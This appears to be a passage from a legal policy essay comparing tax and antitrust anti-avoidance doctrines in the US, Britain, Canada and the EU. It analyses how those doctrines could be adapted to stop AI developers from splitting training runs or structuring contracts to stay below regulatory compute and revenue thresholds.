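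Patel argued that Congress had encouraged small insurers by giving them a tax break. The court answered that Congress hadn't encouraged anyone to deduct payments for something that wasn't insurance. It found that the arrangement failed both the purpose and effect tests, although failing the effect test alone would have been enough.

The court upheld the 20% penalty for 2014 to 2016 and raised it to 40% for 2014 and 2015, because the Patels had disclosed too little with their returns. The IRS had lost this penalty for 2013 because of a failure in its internal approvals. Adequate disclosure need not include every fact, but it must be more than a clue "that would intrigue the likes of Sherlock Holmes", a phrase Jones takes from an earlier case. Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025) concludes that a taxpayer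 can't wait until an audit to disclose.

The court's treatment of the $1.2 million limit in Patel is relevant to drafters of AI law. The business plan for Patel's first insurer promised to keep premiums under the limit and projected $1,145,000 for the first year, about 95% of the maximum. The court treated this kind of targeting as evidence of his purpose, but staying under the limit wasn't what made the arrangement fail. A real insurer that turned away customers at $1.19 million would have issued real policies in return for its premiums.

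Patel has appealed to the Fifth Circuit, according to Lucero's *Eye Doctor Appeals Microcaptive Tax Payments At 5th Circ* (2026). Meanwhile, the Tax Court has followed its decision in his case. Bloomberg Tax's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026) reports a May ruling that the owner of a metal-coating business must pay penalties totalling 40% of his unpaid tax.

### Project Soy

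*Liberty Global* is a harder case because the company exploited a mistake in the law. The 2017 tax reform taxed American companies each year on much of what their foreign subsidiaries earned. It also let them deduct certain dividends from those subsidiaries, on the assumption that the annual tax would cover the other earnings. But the annual tax applied only to a company that still owned the subsidiary on the last day of the subsidiary's tax year.

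Liberty Global, an American telecommunications company with a British parent, worked through sixteen versions of a plan it called Project Soy. Over four days in December 2018, it rearranged the ownership, debts and legal form of its Belgian business, which created $4.8 billion of earnings for tax purposes. Three days before the year ended, its affiliate sold the business to the British parent. The annual tax did not apply to the earnings because no American company owned the business on the last day of the year. But Liberty Global could use them to treat its $2.4 billion gain on the sale as a dividend and deduct all of it. It sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

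The company admitted that the steps before the sale failed both the effect test and the purpose test. It argued only that the doctrine wasn't relevant, because it had followed the code and used only ordinary business choices, such as changing a company's legal form. On 21 April 2026 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the company by two votes to one. The majority held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to get a benefit that Congress did not intend. It judged Project Soy as a single transaction, reasoning that taxpayers could otherwise protect any scheme by building it out of ordinary steps. It didn't decide whether those steps would be exempt on their own.

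Judge Allison Eid, dissenting, thought the majority had given the government "a blank check" to attack any transaction it disliked. On her reading of the older cases, courts used the doctrine to interpret words that describe an economic fact. A court can ask whether a taxpayer who claims a "loss" lost anything, or whether one who claims interest on "indebtedness" had a real debt. But when to sell a business is simply the owner's choice. She also pointed out that the government would have treated the same earnings as real, and taxed them, if the sale had come on 31 December instead of 28 December. That is a good argument that the earnings were not artificial, but Liberty Global had already conceded the point it would have supported.

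On 17 August 2026, the Tenth Circuit declined to rehear *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* before all twelve active judges, three of whom had voted for a rehearing. Only the Supreme Court could now reverse the decision. The law firm Davis Polk thinks the ruling is in tension with *Patel* and offers little guidance. The Tax Court in *Patel* and the Tenth Circuit both found the doctrine relevant, but the Tax Court compared earlier cases, while the Tenth Circuit asked what Congress intended. The Tenth Circuit majority called the dispute over a separate relevance step "a red herring" and did not resolve it.

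The next test may be *Harty*, a pending Tax Court case about sellers who receive cash for their property immediately but defer tax on the gain. In a brief in the case, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026), an advocacy group, argues that the doctrine's relevance needs clear limits so that taxpayers have fair notice and courts don't take over Congress's role.

### Translating the two tests for AI

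In an AI statute, the tests might apply to any arrangement that keeps a model or developer below a threshold. The regulator would disregard the arrangement unless, regulatory effects aside, it meaningfully changed the model's abilities, cost or use and the developer had a substantial purpose for it. Almost every phrase in this rule would be harder to define than it first appears.

"Apart from regulatory effects" is too broad. The regulatory realities in *Frank Lyon* counted in the taxpayer's favour, because banking rules had kept the bank from financing its headquarters in the usual way. Similarly, a developer may have legitimate reasons to divide its training between two countries, such as data protection law or export controls. The clause should therefore exclude only effects under the AI statute itself and under similar frontier AI laws. If it left out similar laws, a developer in New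 York could defend itself by proving that it had been trying to avoid California's law. Section 7701(o) similarly treats related state income tax savings like federal ones.

If a developer argues that its approach was cheaper, it can count savings on chips and electricity as an ordinary benefit, but not savings on audits and safety reports, which are regulatory effects.

An AI version of the test would have to drop "economic position" altogether. Patel's insurance pool mostly moved money in a circle, but any training run of 7 × 10^25 operations uses up tens of millions of dollars and produces something valuable, so every AI arrangement would pass a test of whether the company's finances had changed. Better substitutes are the model's abilities, its cost to train or run, and how customers use it, each compared with the model the developer would have made without the arrangement.

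In the case of the two sister companies whose parent merges their separately trained models, the regulator would compare the merged model with a single model trained with their combined 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the merged model has about the same abilities, costs as much to run and goes to the same customers, the division changed only the legal result, so the regulator would ignore it and count 1.4 × 10^26. If one company had specialised in biology and the other in software, and the merged model was better at both than the single model, the division would pass the effect test and the outcome would depend on the purpose test.

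The comparison is also the part of the test that carries over least well to AI law. A taxpayer's accounts record its position before and after a transaction, but nobody trained the single large model, so the regulator has to estimate how it would have performed.

A drafter also has to decide whether the regulator should test the whole plan or only part of it. In *Liberty Global* the government wanted the court to look at the whole plan, because some of the steps looked innocent on their own. In AI cases the developer will usually want the whole plan tested, because it produced a real and useful model. The court in *Liberty Global* disregarded the three steps that created the earnings and left the sale in place. An AI clause could likewise direct the regulator to test the feature that brings the count below the threshold, such as the division between companies, and leave the training itself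 alone.

Contracts between companies are closer to the original tax cases. Suppose the laboratory that stays under the revenue threshold by licensing its model to an independent cloud company also receives $1 billion of computing from that company for "joint research" that nobody carries out. The laboratory is then receiving much of its sales income in another form, and a regulator could treat the computing as revenue for the same reason that the Tax Court looked through Patel's pool.

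### Empty steps and cheaper models

The present-value comparison can be adapted too. Suppose dividing the work between the sister companies costs $8 million in duplicated staff and merging work, and saves $500,000 by using idle chips. Staying below the threshold saves $6 million a year in compliance costs for three years, which is worth about $16.3 million today at a 5% discount rate. The parent gains $8.8 million overall but would lose $7.5 million without the regulatory saving, so escaping the statute seems to be the only reason to divide the work.

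Suppose a developer distils an existing model into a smaller one, using 9 × 10^25 operations where training from scratch would have taken 2 × 10^26. The smaller model costs $0.40 per million tokens to run, compared with $1 for a large one. If customers use 500 trillion tokens a year, the developer saves $300 million a year, fifty times the $6 million it saves on compliance. The model passes the effect test because it's much cheaper to run, and it passes the purpose test because that saving is a substantial purpose. An email from the company's lawyers celebrating the lower compute figure wouldn't change the result, since the purpose test allows mixed motives.

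That answer is right if the aim is to catch artificial arrangements, but it may be wrong if the legislature is worried about what models can do, because the distilled model could be as dangerous as the large one. Covering the distilled model would require an equivalence clause.

The present-value comparison also has a flaw when applied to AI. In tax, the amount the taxpayer saves is the amount the government loses, so a large saving means a large harm. A developer's savings on compliance costs don't measure the public's loss in this way. A division that saved $7 million on electricity and $6 million on compliance would do well in the comparison, even if it removed safety duties from one of the world's most capable models. A drafter could count a poor ratio against the developer without treating a good ratio as decisive.

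Suppose a developer planned a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations but stopped at 9.8 × 10^25 on legal advice, plainly to stay below the regulatory threshold. Unlike the Averill transaction, early stopping contains no empty step for the regulator to disregard. Even if the regulator ignored the decision to stop, the remaining 7 × 10^24 operations were never run, so the model is below the threshold in substance as well as form. Someone who turns down overtime to stay in a lower tax bracket is in the same position. A legislature that objects to early stopping would do better to lower the threshold.

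The tax penalties are harder to carry over to AI law. They are set at 20% or 40% of the unpaid tax, and a developer that avoids a safety law has no equivalent sum. The incentive to disclose would still be useful, because it brings doubtful arrangements to the regulator's attention early. But almost everyone files a tax return, while a developer below the threshold may file nothing. Doubling the penalty for nondisclosure works only if developers near the threshold have a filing in which to disclose. Strict liability would also be severe in the first years of an AI statute, before any court had explained the test.

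### The need for a baseline

The most serious objection to borrowing the doctrine for AI law is that a court can't identify an unintended benefit without knowing which benefits the legislature intended. In *Liberty Global*, that intent was clear from the 2017 reform. Congress meant the annual tax and the dividend deduction to work together, and the company didn't argue on appeal that Congress had wanted the result the company obtained.

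A new AI statute may offer much less evidence of its purpose. A limit of 10^26 operations, for example, could have been set for either of two reasons. It could be a simple way to identify dangerous models, in which case splitting a training run to stay under it would defeat the law. It could also mark the point below which the legislature decided to leave developers alone, or wanted to encourage them to train with less compute. In that case, a developer who stays under the limit is doing what the legislature meant to allow or encourage, like the company that buys clean-energy credits.

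The Tax Court's method wouldn't help at first, because there are no earlier AI cases to compare. Judge Eid's approach would help in part. Words such as "train" and "model" describe facts, so a judge could ask whether the two sister companies had really trained two models or one. But the approach would help little with the numerical threshold, since 9.8 × 10^25 is less than 10^26 in substance as well as in form.

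Even in tax, where advisers can consult ninety years of decisions, industry groups complain that the Tenth Circuit's approach lets the IRS challenge routine transactions that comply with the code, according to Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global*. A developer planning a training run would have no such decisions to consult.

A specific purpose section can supply much of the missing baseline. It could state that the compute threshold exists to exempt developers whose models are less capable or cheaper to build, and that splitting one project among several companies or runs does not qualify a developer for that exemption. It could also list choices that developers remain free to make for any reason, such as using more efficient training methods, building a cheaper model or ending a run early. A section that mentioned only "public safety" would be nearly useless, because one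 could argue that almost any model affects it, and it would justify Eid's complaint about a blank check.

The list of permitted choices belongs in the statute's operative text. When Congress codified the economic substance doctrine, a House committee report listed basic business choices that the doctrine was not meant to disturb, but Congress left the list out of section 7701(o). Liberty Global relied on that list, and the trial judge answered that the statute itself contained no exceptions.

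Writing a purpose section will be politically harder than it sounds, because legislators who agree on the 10^26 threshold may disagree about its purpose and would have to settle that disagreement. If they leave the section out, a court will have to infer the purpose from hearings and sponsors' statements. For the FRONTIER Act, those would include Representative Franklin's remark about sparing smaller innovators. A court could use that remark to explain the link to research spending, but not to decide whether a large company may divide a training run.

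## General anti-avoidance rules in Britain, Canada and the European Union

Britain and Canada each have a general anti-avoidance rule, a statutory rule against avoidance across a whole field of law. Both rules make abuse of the tax provisions part of the statutory test, whereas American courts first have to decide whether the economic substance doctrine is relevant. The EU has a similar rule for company tax, as well as an older, judge-made principle against abuse of law that applies well beyond tax. That principle might help to enforce the EU's AI Act, which has no general anti-avoidance clause.

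### Britain's double reasonableness test

In 2010 the British government asked Graham Aaronson, a tax barrister, to study whether the country needed a general anti-avoidance rule. His group recommended a narrow one aimed at abusive schemes, and Parliament enacted a version of it in Part 5 of the *Finance Act 2013*.

The British rule applies only if one could reasonably conclude that a tax advantage was a main purpose of an arrangement. Many ordinary business decisions meet that condition, so the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), must also prove that the arrangement was abusive, meaning that it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action".

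HMRC's *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020) explains that the test uses the word "reasonable" twice because people may disagree about whether an arrangement was reasonable. An arrangement isn't abusive if someone could reasonably consider it reasonable, even if the judge would not.

In deciding this, a court considers whether the results fit the principles and policy behind the tax provisions, whether the steps were contrived or abnormal, and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law. If the arrangement follows established practice that HMRC had accepted, that counts in the taxpayer's favour. HMRC's example of a tax-saving choice that the rule doesn't normally apply to is a trader setting up a company and leaving the profits in it instead of drawing a larger salary.

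Applied to AI, this test would distinguish cases that a test of motive alone would not. Early stopping and ordinary distillation would usually pass as reasonable choices. But if two sister companies merged models they had trained separately, with no technical reason for dividing the work, a regulator could call the division contrived.

If HMRC proves abuse, it makes whatever adjustments are "just and reasonable", and these can create a tax liability where none existed. The taxpayer may also owe a penalty of 60% of the tax advantage. Other people affected by the adjustments can claim relief, so that HMRC doesn't tax the same money twice.

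### The advisory panel

HMRC normally can't make a final adjustment under the rule until it has obtained an independent advisory panel's opinion on the arrangement or an equivalent one. Three panel members consider each case. According to ICAS's *Dirty dozen*, they decide whether the arrangement was a reasonable course of action, which is a simpler question than the one the courts answer. A court must take the panel's opinion into account but needn't follow it.

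Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) found that HMRC had published 19 opinions by June 2022, and that at least 80% of them concerned contrived ways of paying employees or directors. All had gone against the taxpayer. This record is a poor guide to difficult cases, because HMRC chooses what to refer and had mostly referred similar schemes. By 2021 HMRC had used the opinions in more than 3,700 notices to taxpayers, many of whom had bought the same scheme from a promoter.

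The GAAR Advisory Panel (2022) sided with a taxpayer for the first time in an opinion dated 26 April. British law taxes a company with few owners when it lends money to one of them, unless the borrower repays within nine months of the end of the company's accounting year. In this case, an owner owed his company almost £10 million and repaid it on time with money borrowed from the company's subsidiary.

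The panel accepted that this defeated the policy of the tax, but it found no contrived steps. The subsidiary had substantial assets of its own, and its loan created a new potential tax charge. The legislation covered loans by a company but didn't deal with groups. The panel called this omission "a big and obvious matter" that the anti-abuse rule couldn't put right. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons also concluded in *GAAR advisory panel backs UK taxpayer in anti-abuse dispute for first time* that only new legislation can close some gaps.

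Whiscombe (2022), in *Reasonable to avoid s 455, but is it an unreasonable charge?*, points out that the outcome depended heavily on how HMRC described the arrangement. The owner later repaid the subsidiary with a new loan from the parent company, which had borrowed the money from the subsidiary. Emails from the finance team discussed "cycling" the loan. But HMRC's notice covered only events up to February 2017, before this repayment, and the panel saw no evidence that the owner had planned all the loans together. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it challenged one training run and left out the merger that followed.

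The panel remains active but can be slow to give opinions. HMRC referred an inheritance tax scheme on 13 June 2025, and the GAAR Advisory Panel's *Opinion Notice issued on 30 January 2026* (2026) took more than seven months. It went against the taxpayer, as did a July opinion on disguised pay from the GAAR Advisory Panel (2026). The panel's official page, *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel*, lists six members, appointed by HMRC's commissioners. They are unpaid, and when ICAEW's *GAAR Advisory Panel seeks new members* advertised the role in 2022, members were expected to meet four or five times a year.

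Since 2020 HMRC has been able to issue a "protective" notice of its proposed adjustments before the panel has seen the case. If the taxpayer doesn't appeal, the adjustments become final without the panel's opinion, though the 60% penalty doesn't apply. Murray (2020) argued in the *British Tax Review* that the 2020 changes circumvent crucial safeguards. A drafter who copies the panel into AI law should decide whether a developer that misses an appeal deadline loses its right to an opinion.

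### Canada and the purchase of old losses

Canada's general anti-avoidance rule dates from 1988. Parliament was tired of closing one loophole after another, only to find that each new provision created more. A court applies the rule in three steps:

1. Did the taxpayer receive a tax benefit?
2. Was there an avoidance transaction, meaning one with the required tax purpose?
3. Did the transaction misuse or abuse the provisions it relied on?

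The taxpayer bears the burden of proof on the first two steps and the government on the third, where the abuse must be clear.

The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023). A struggling drug research company had about C$90 million in unused losses and other tax deductions and credits, but no profits to set them against. Canadian law lets a company carry losses forward, but the company generally loses them if someone acquires control of it and it stops carrying on the same or a similar business. "Control" here means holding enough votes to elect a majority of the board.

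Matco, a venture capital firm, arranged to get the benefits of control without holding a majority of the votes. It paid almost C$3 million for a debenture, a form of debt, that it later converted into 35% of the company's voting shares and all the non-voting ones. Under their contract, the company could do almost nothing except consider the business opportunity Matco would bring it. Matco's managing director also bought 100 shares beforehand, partly to keep the contract from counting as an agreement among all the shareholders, which could have given Matco control in law. The company moved its old business out, took the name Deans Knight, raised C$100 million to invest in corporate debt, and deducted nearly C$65 million from its income.

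The Supreme Court ruled against the company by seven to one. Justice Rowe distinguished the reason for a provision from the means Parliament had chosen to carry it out. Here the means was counting votes, and the reason was to prevent unrelated people from acquiring a company in order to use its losses against the income of another business. He found that this had happened. He also rejected the argument that a precise provision leaves no room for the general rule, since people abuse precise provisions too.

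Justice Côté, dissenting, answered that Parliament had deliberately chosen the voting test over a broader test of influence. She reasoned that drafters who leave a highly foreseeable gap open probably meant to, so using it isn't abuse. EY notes that Parliament has since added section 256.1, which specifically targets this kind of planning. The amendment fits either opinion, because it shows both that Parliament disliked the result and that Parliament could prevent it by ordinary legislation. Ding (2023), in *Blurred Lines*, described the decision as a step towards a "results-driven" rule.

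*Deans Knight* is the closest tax precedent for contracts that could get around an AI statute's definition of an affiliate. Suppose a cloud company with $5 billion in revenue owns 35% of a laboratory, chooses its directors by contract and can veto its model releases. If the statute defined "control" only as a majority of votes, the laboratory would report only its own $100 million in revenue and avoid the heavier duties of a large developer. On Justice Rowe's reasoning, a court would ask why the statute adds affiliates' revenue. If the reason is that duties should reflect the resources behind a model, the contract frustrates that purpose.

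The Canadian majority and the British panel seem to disagree about obvious gaps. The panel thought a big enough gap was for Parliament to fix, while Justice Rowe said the rule can apply even to avoidance that Canada's Parliament foresaw. But he accepted that evidence that Parliament knew about a strategy and accepted it would matter. New York's legislature removed wording on distilled models from the RAISE Act, so a developer there could argue, even under the Canadian approach, that the state had knowingly left distillation outside the Act.

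### What Canada changed in 2024

The court in *Deans Knight* applied the older version of the rule, which required a tax benefit to be the taxpayer's "primary purpose" (BLG 2023, written while the amendments were still a proposal). For transactions from 1 January 2024, it is enough that a tax benefit was one of the main purposes, which brings Canada close to Britain on this point.

The amendments also made economic substance part of the third step. A significant lack of it is an important consideration that tends to indicate abuse. Signs of this include money moving in a circle, an expected tax benefit larger than the expected non-tax return, and a purpose that is almost entirely about tax. Unlike the American statute, the Canadian one doesn't make a lack of substance decisive. A court must still consider the purpose of the provisions, so the rule doesn't deny a tax credit to a company that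 claims it exactly as Parliament intended.

A taxpayer now faces a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit and a three-year extension of the period in which the tax authority can reassess the tax. The taxpayer can avoid both by disclosing the transaction to the authority in time.

### The EU's principle against abuse

The EU's version began with a case about the refunds that the European Community paid to exporters of farm products. In the 1980s Emsland-Stärke, a German company, claimed refunds on potato starch products that it sent to Switzerland and that came straight back to Germany unaltered. In its *Emsland-Stärke* judgment of 2000, the European Court of Justice set out a two-part test for abuse: the person met a rule's formal conditions without achieving its purpose (the objective part), and created those conditions artificially to obtain the advantage (the subjective part). The court added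 that having to repay such a refund is not a penalty, only the consequence of never having been entitled to it.

*Halifax* (2006) extended the principle to value added tax (VAT). A bank could reclaim less than 5% of the VAT on its new call centres, so it passed the building work through related companies to reclaim all of it. The court held that this would be abuse if the result was contrary to the purpose of the VAT rules and the "essential aim" was a tax advantage. The tax authority should then treat the transactions as if the abusive part hadn't happened.

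In 2019 the court went further in a group of cases from Denmark, including *N Luxembourg 1* and *T Danmark*. Danish companies had paid interest and dividends to companies elsewhere in the EU, free of Danish tax under two directives. The tax authority suspected that the recipients were conduits for owners outside the EU. The companies argued that Denmark had to grant the exemption because it had no general statutory rule against such arrangements. The court held that nobody may rely on EU law for abusive ends, so national authorities must refuse the benefit even if their own legislation contains no rule requiring them to.

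Member states now also have a written rule for company tax. Article 6 of the Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive, which they had to apply from 2019, requires them to ignore arrangements that aren't "genuine". The rule covers an arrangement if it lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality and one of its main purposes was to gain a tax advantage that defeats the purpose of the tax law.

### Could the principle reach the AI Act?

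The Danish cases provide the best argument that the EU principle against abuse of law could apply to the AI Act, which is also EU law. The principle doesn't depend on a clause in the legislation, and the Court of Justice has applied it to farm subsidies, VAT and social security.

The EU abuse test from Emsland-Stärke would work best against false claims to an exemption, such as the one for scientific research. Suppose a company calls its paying customers "research partners" and has each sign a research plan that nobody carries out. The company meets the terms of the exemption on paper but defeats its purpose. It has also created the conditions for the exemption artificially, much as Emsland-Stärke did by sending goods to Switzerland and back.

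The principle is harder to apply to the compute threshold. The duties for models with systemic risk never applied to a developer that stays below 10^25 operations, so it isn't claiming a refund or an exemption. The Commission could reply that the Danish companies also wanted to avoid a burden, but those companies relied on an EU exemption from a tax that Danish law otherwise imposed. With the developer, a court would have to use the principle to impose a duty whose conditions the developer hadn't met.

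Developers could also cite *Centros* (1999), in which a Danish couple set up a British company to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement. The court held that choosing the country with the least restrictive company law isn't abuse in itself. Developers could argue by analogy that choosing a smaller training run isn't abuse in itself either.

Even a successful argument might not support a fine. In *Halifax* the court said that a penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. The AI Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching their duties. A provider that was covered only because of an unwritten principle could object that it had no clear warning. The Commission could more easily defend requiring the provider to comply from then on.

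The Commission often won't need the principle. If two sister companies each trained a model with 7 × 10^24 operations and then merged the models, the Commission could argue that the act's broad definition of cumulative compute already covers the total of 1.4 × 10^25. It can also designate models below the threshold, and a court might ask why it hadn't used that power instead. The principle is therefore a plausible remedy for sham exemptions but a weak one for low compute figures, and a legislature that wants to control those figures should write an anti-evasion clause.

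### Choosing between the tests

| Rule | Required motive | Who decides | What happens to the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | One of the main purposes | HMRC after a panel opinion, then the courts | Just and reasonable adjustments, with a 60% penalty |
| Canada since 2024 | One of the main purposes | The tax authority, then the courts | Loss of the benefit, with a 25% penalty unless disclosed |
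| EU principle | Essential aim | National authorities and courts, guided by the Court of Justice | Treatment as if the abuse hadn't happened, with no penalty unless legislation provides one |
| Article 6 | One of the main purposes | National authorities and courts | The authority ignores it and calculates the tax under national law |

The differences between these motive tests would affect outcomes. The divided training run described earlier saves $7 million on electricity and $6 million on compliance. The electricity saving would probably satisfy the American purpose test and defeat a claim that avoidance was the essential aim. It might also have kept the run outside the old Canadian test, because the larger saving did not come from avoidance. Under the "one of the main purposes" test, the regulator could go on to examine the division itself.

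That lower standard suits AI, where almost every method of avoidance also has some commercial benefit. But it needs a demanding second stage, because otherwise it would catch any developer whose lawyers had mentioned the threshold. The British factors provide that stage, and the Canadian burden of proof fits well with them. The developer should have to explain its purpose, since it holds the planning documents, and the regulator should have to prove abuse.

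The double reasonableness test is less suitable for AI law as it stands. Tax advisers can judge what is reasonable against decades of shared practice, but in a new field someone could reasonably defend almost any novel arrangement. A legislature could require the regulator to meet the double test before imposing a penalty, but only the panel's simpler test before applying safety duties from then on. If the regulator applies those duties by mistake, the developer has to do some extra compliance work, and the regulator can correct the mistake.

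The remedy in an AI law should follow Britain's flexible wording, which allows "just and reasonable" adjustments. Denying a benefit makes sense when the benefit is money, but a regulator can't make a developer run pre-release tests on a model that is already out. Adjustments could instead require testing now, incident reports from now on, and treating two sister companies as one developer. Canada's relief for early disclosure would encourage developers to come forward while the regulator could still act.

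Britain's panel is the part of these rules most useful to a regulator with little case law, because its published opinions can guide developers years before the first appeal reaches a court. Only HMRC can refer a case to the panel, usually after the event, but a developer about to spend $100 million on a training run should be able to ask for an opinion beforehand. Seven months is too long to wait, so the statute should set a deadline of perhaps sixty days, and the members would have to be paid to meet it. They would also need to be experts in machine learning without financial ties to the laboratories, and few people are. Publishing opinions anonymously would protect very little, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and readers could often identify the company from its training plan. The panel might therefore have to remove the technical details from its published reasoning.

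## Adding up steps split to stay under a limit

Under a general anti-avoidance rule, a regulator must work out the purpose of a law before acting. Several fields have narrower rules for the simplest kind of avoidance, dividing one large thing into pieces that each fall below a limit. American tax courts can treat the pieces as one, banking law makes the division a crime, and under merger law the division doesn't change whether companies must notify the authorities. The rules differ mainly in how much the government must prove about what people planned.

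### When tax courts join steps

The step transaction doctrine treats formally separate steps as one transaction if they are really parts of a whole. Courts have not agreed on a single test, but the U.S. Tax Court's *Penrod, Robert A., et al. v. Comm* (1987) describes three that they use.

Under the binding commitment test, a court treats two steps as one only if someone was already legally obliged to take the second when the first took place. The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968). A telephone company moved part of its business into a new company and offered its shareholders rights to about 57% of the new stock in 1961 and the rest in 1963. The shareholders wanted the court to treat the two offers as one tax-free distribution. The court refused because nothing in 1961 obliged the company to make the second offer. The test is easy to apply because a judge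 only has to read the contracts, but people can defeat it by leaving the second step out of the contracts. The Tenth Circuit said in *Associated Wholesale Grocers Inc v. United States* (1991) that courts had seldom used the test since *Gordon*.

Under the end result test, a court treats several steps as one transaction if the parties planned them that way from the start. In 1946 the owners of Jack & Heintz, a wartime arms maker, sold it for $5 million in cash plus shares in the buyer. The buyer's representatives assured them that a public offering would turn those shares into cash within 30 days, though the contract didn't mention this. The offering fell through, and the owners sold their shares privately that August. The Tax Court still treated both sales as one transaction, because the owners had intended all along to sell their shares for cash.

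Under the interdependence test, a court treats steps as one transaction if the first would have been pointless without the others. In the Seventh Circuit's *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois, Inc. v. C. I. R* (1982), a group of restaurant owners wanted cash for their business, but McDonald's wanted to pay in stock for accounting reasons. The businesses merged in April 1973, and the owners received stock that McDonald's agreed to register for sale. They sold nearly all of it in October. The Tax Court had treated the merger and the sale as separate because no contract obliged the owners to sell. The Seventh Circuit treated them as one transaction because the merger wouldn't have happened without the assurance that the owners could sell. McDonald's had asked for this result, which gave its subsidiaries larger tax deductions.

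*Penrod* involved almost the same deal. Jack Penrod and his relatives exchanged their restaurants for McDonald's stock in May 1975 and sold 90% of it the following January. The Tax Court treated the exchange and the sale as separate because it believed the family had meant to keep the stock. Penrod had never asked for cash, and as late as October his controller told a bank that Penrod would keep about $2 million of the shares as collateral. Later regulations changed the tax rule at issue in both cases, but the cases still show how much can depend on evidence of a plan.

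The three tests would also give different results for the two sister companies whose parent merges their separately trained models. The binding commitment test would probably miss them, because a parent that controls both companies doesn't need a contract to merge their models. The end result test would cover them if the parent had planned the merger when training began. The interdependence test might not cover them, since each company could have sold its model separately. That test works better when one company stops a run halfway and another finishes it, because a half-trained model is worth little by itself.

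Joining steps can also catch arrangements that a purpose test would miss. In *Associated Wholesale Grocers*, a wholesaler transferred a subsidiary to a buyer and bought back everything except one supermarket the same day, hoping to claim a tax loss of about $2.35 million. The first contract ended automatically if the second did. The Tenth Circuit joined the two and held that a valid business reason for the structure was no defence. Under that approach, a developer couldn't keep the parts of a divided training run separate by showing that dividing it saved some electricity.

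### The gambler and the $10,000 limit

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Since 1987 federal law has forbidden customers to "structure" a transaction, meaning to split it so that the bank doesn't file a report. Structuring is an offence even if the customer earned the money honestly.

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino, and a week later he returned with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report the cash but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report. It lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him, and he went from bank to bank buying cheques for less than $10,000 each. He admitted that he knew about the banks' duty to report and had meant to avoid triggering it, and a jury convicted him.

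The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994) reversed Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. The section against structuring required only that a person intend to evade the report, but the criminal penalties were in a different section, which applied to anyone "willfully violating" the reporting law. The majority held that "willfully" required prosecutors to prove that Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal. Justice Ginsburg observed that people may split deposits for fairly harmless reasons, such as fear of burglary, and gave the example of a shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 twice a week to reduce her risk of a tax audit.

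According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, prosecutors then had to drop many pending cases because investigators generally hadn't collected evidence of what defendants knew about the law. Within nine months, Congress gave structuring its own penalty provision without the word "willfully". Since then, prosecutors have needed to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the reporting requirement, so the shopkeeper in Ginsburg's example would now be guilty.

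Drafters of an anti-evasion clause for AI should therefore distinguish between intending to stay below the threshold and knowing that the method is illegal. Requiring proof of that knowledge would be especially unwise when the regulated companies have good lawyers. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that a defendant who relied in good faith on a lawyer's advice might lack the intent required for related reporting offences. A developer could get a lawyer's letter approving its divided run before training started, then use it as a defence. Drafters also need to check the statute's general penalty section, because the knowledge requirement in *Ratzlaf* came from the word "willfully" in that section. Williams argues in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes* that the court's strict reading may still apply to other offences that use the word.

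The proof required should again depend on the consequence. The regulator shouldn't have to prove anyone's state of mind to add two runs together, but a fine should require proof that the developer meant to stay under the threshold. A legislature has a much better reason to adopt the *Ratzlaf* standard if the penalty is prison.

### Merger notification

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, American companies must notify the antitrust agencies of acquisitions above a certain value and wait for a review before completing them. The regulations make a buyer add new purchases to shares it already holds in the same company, so it can't avoid the limit by buying a few shares at a time.

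An example in the FTC's *§ 801.90* (2010) shows how a buyer could get around this rule. The owner of twenty hardware stores, each a separate company, sells them to one buyer under five $12 million contracts on successive days. The ordinary rule doesn't add the sales together, because each day's stores have left the seller's group before the next sale. Each contract is below the limit, then $50 million before inflation adjustments, but together they total $60 million. Section 801.90 disregards any transaction or device used "for the purpose of avoiding" the act's obligations and applies the act to the substance, which here is a single sale. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions or devices for avoidance* uses almost the same words for reviews of foreign investment.

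In 2016 Toshiba wanted to sell its medical equipment business to Canon and receive the money before its financial year ended on 31 March, which left no time for antitrust review. A new company bought all the voting shares for $900, while Canon paid about $6 billion for one non-voting share and options on the voting shares. Canon later notified the antitrust agencies and then exercised its options. The FTC rejected the argument that a legitimate business reason excused this structure. It considers whether the benefit the companies wanted came from avoiding or delaying notification. Toshiba got its money early only because the companies delayed notification, whereas a tax saving unrelated to notification would have been an acceptable reason for the structure.

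The FTC's approach would be useful in AI law. Suppose a developer divides a training run so that it can skip the required safety tests and release its model three months before a competitor. It could truthfully say its purpose was to win customers, but it gained the three months by avoiding the tests. The approach is less helpful when dividing a run also saves money for unrelated reasons, because the agency's explanation doesn't cover how to weigh the two benefits.

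A buyer who deliberately stops just below the value limit doesn't violate the rule, because the purchase is below the limit in substance too, like a training run stopped early. Enforcement has been sporadic, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), and the penalties have been small. Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million, about 0.04% of the deal's price.

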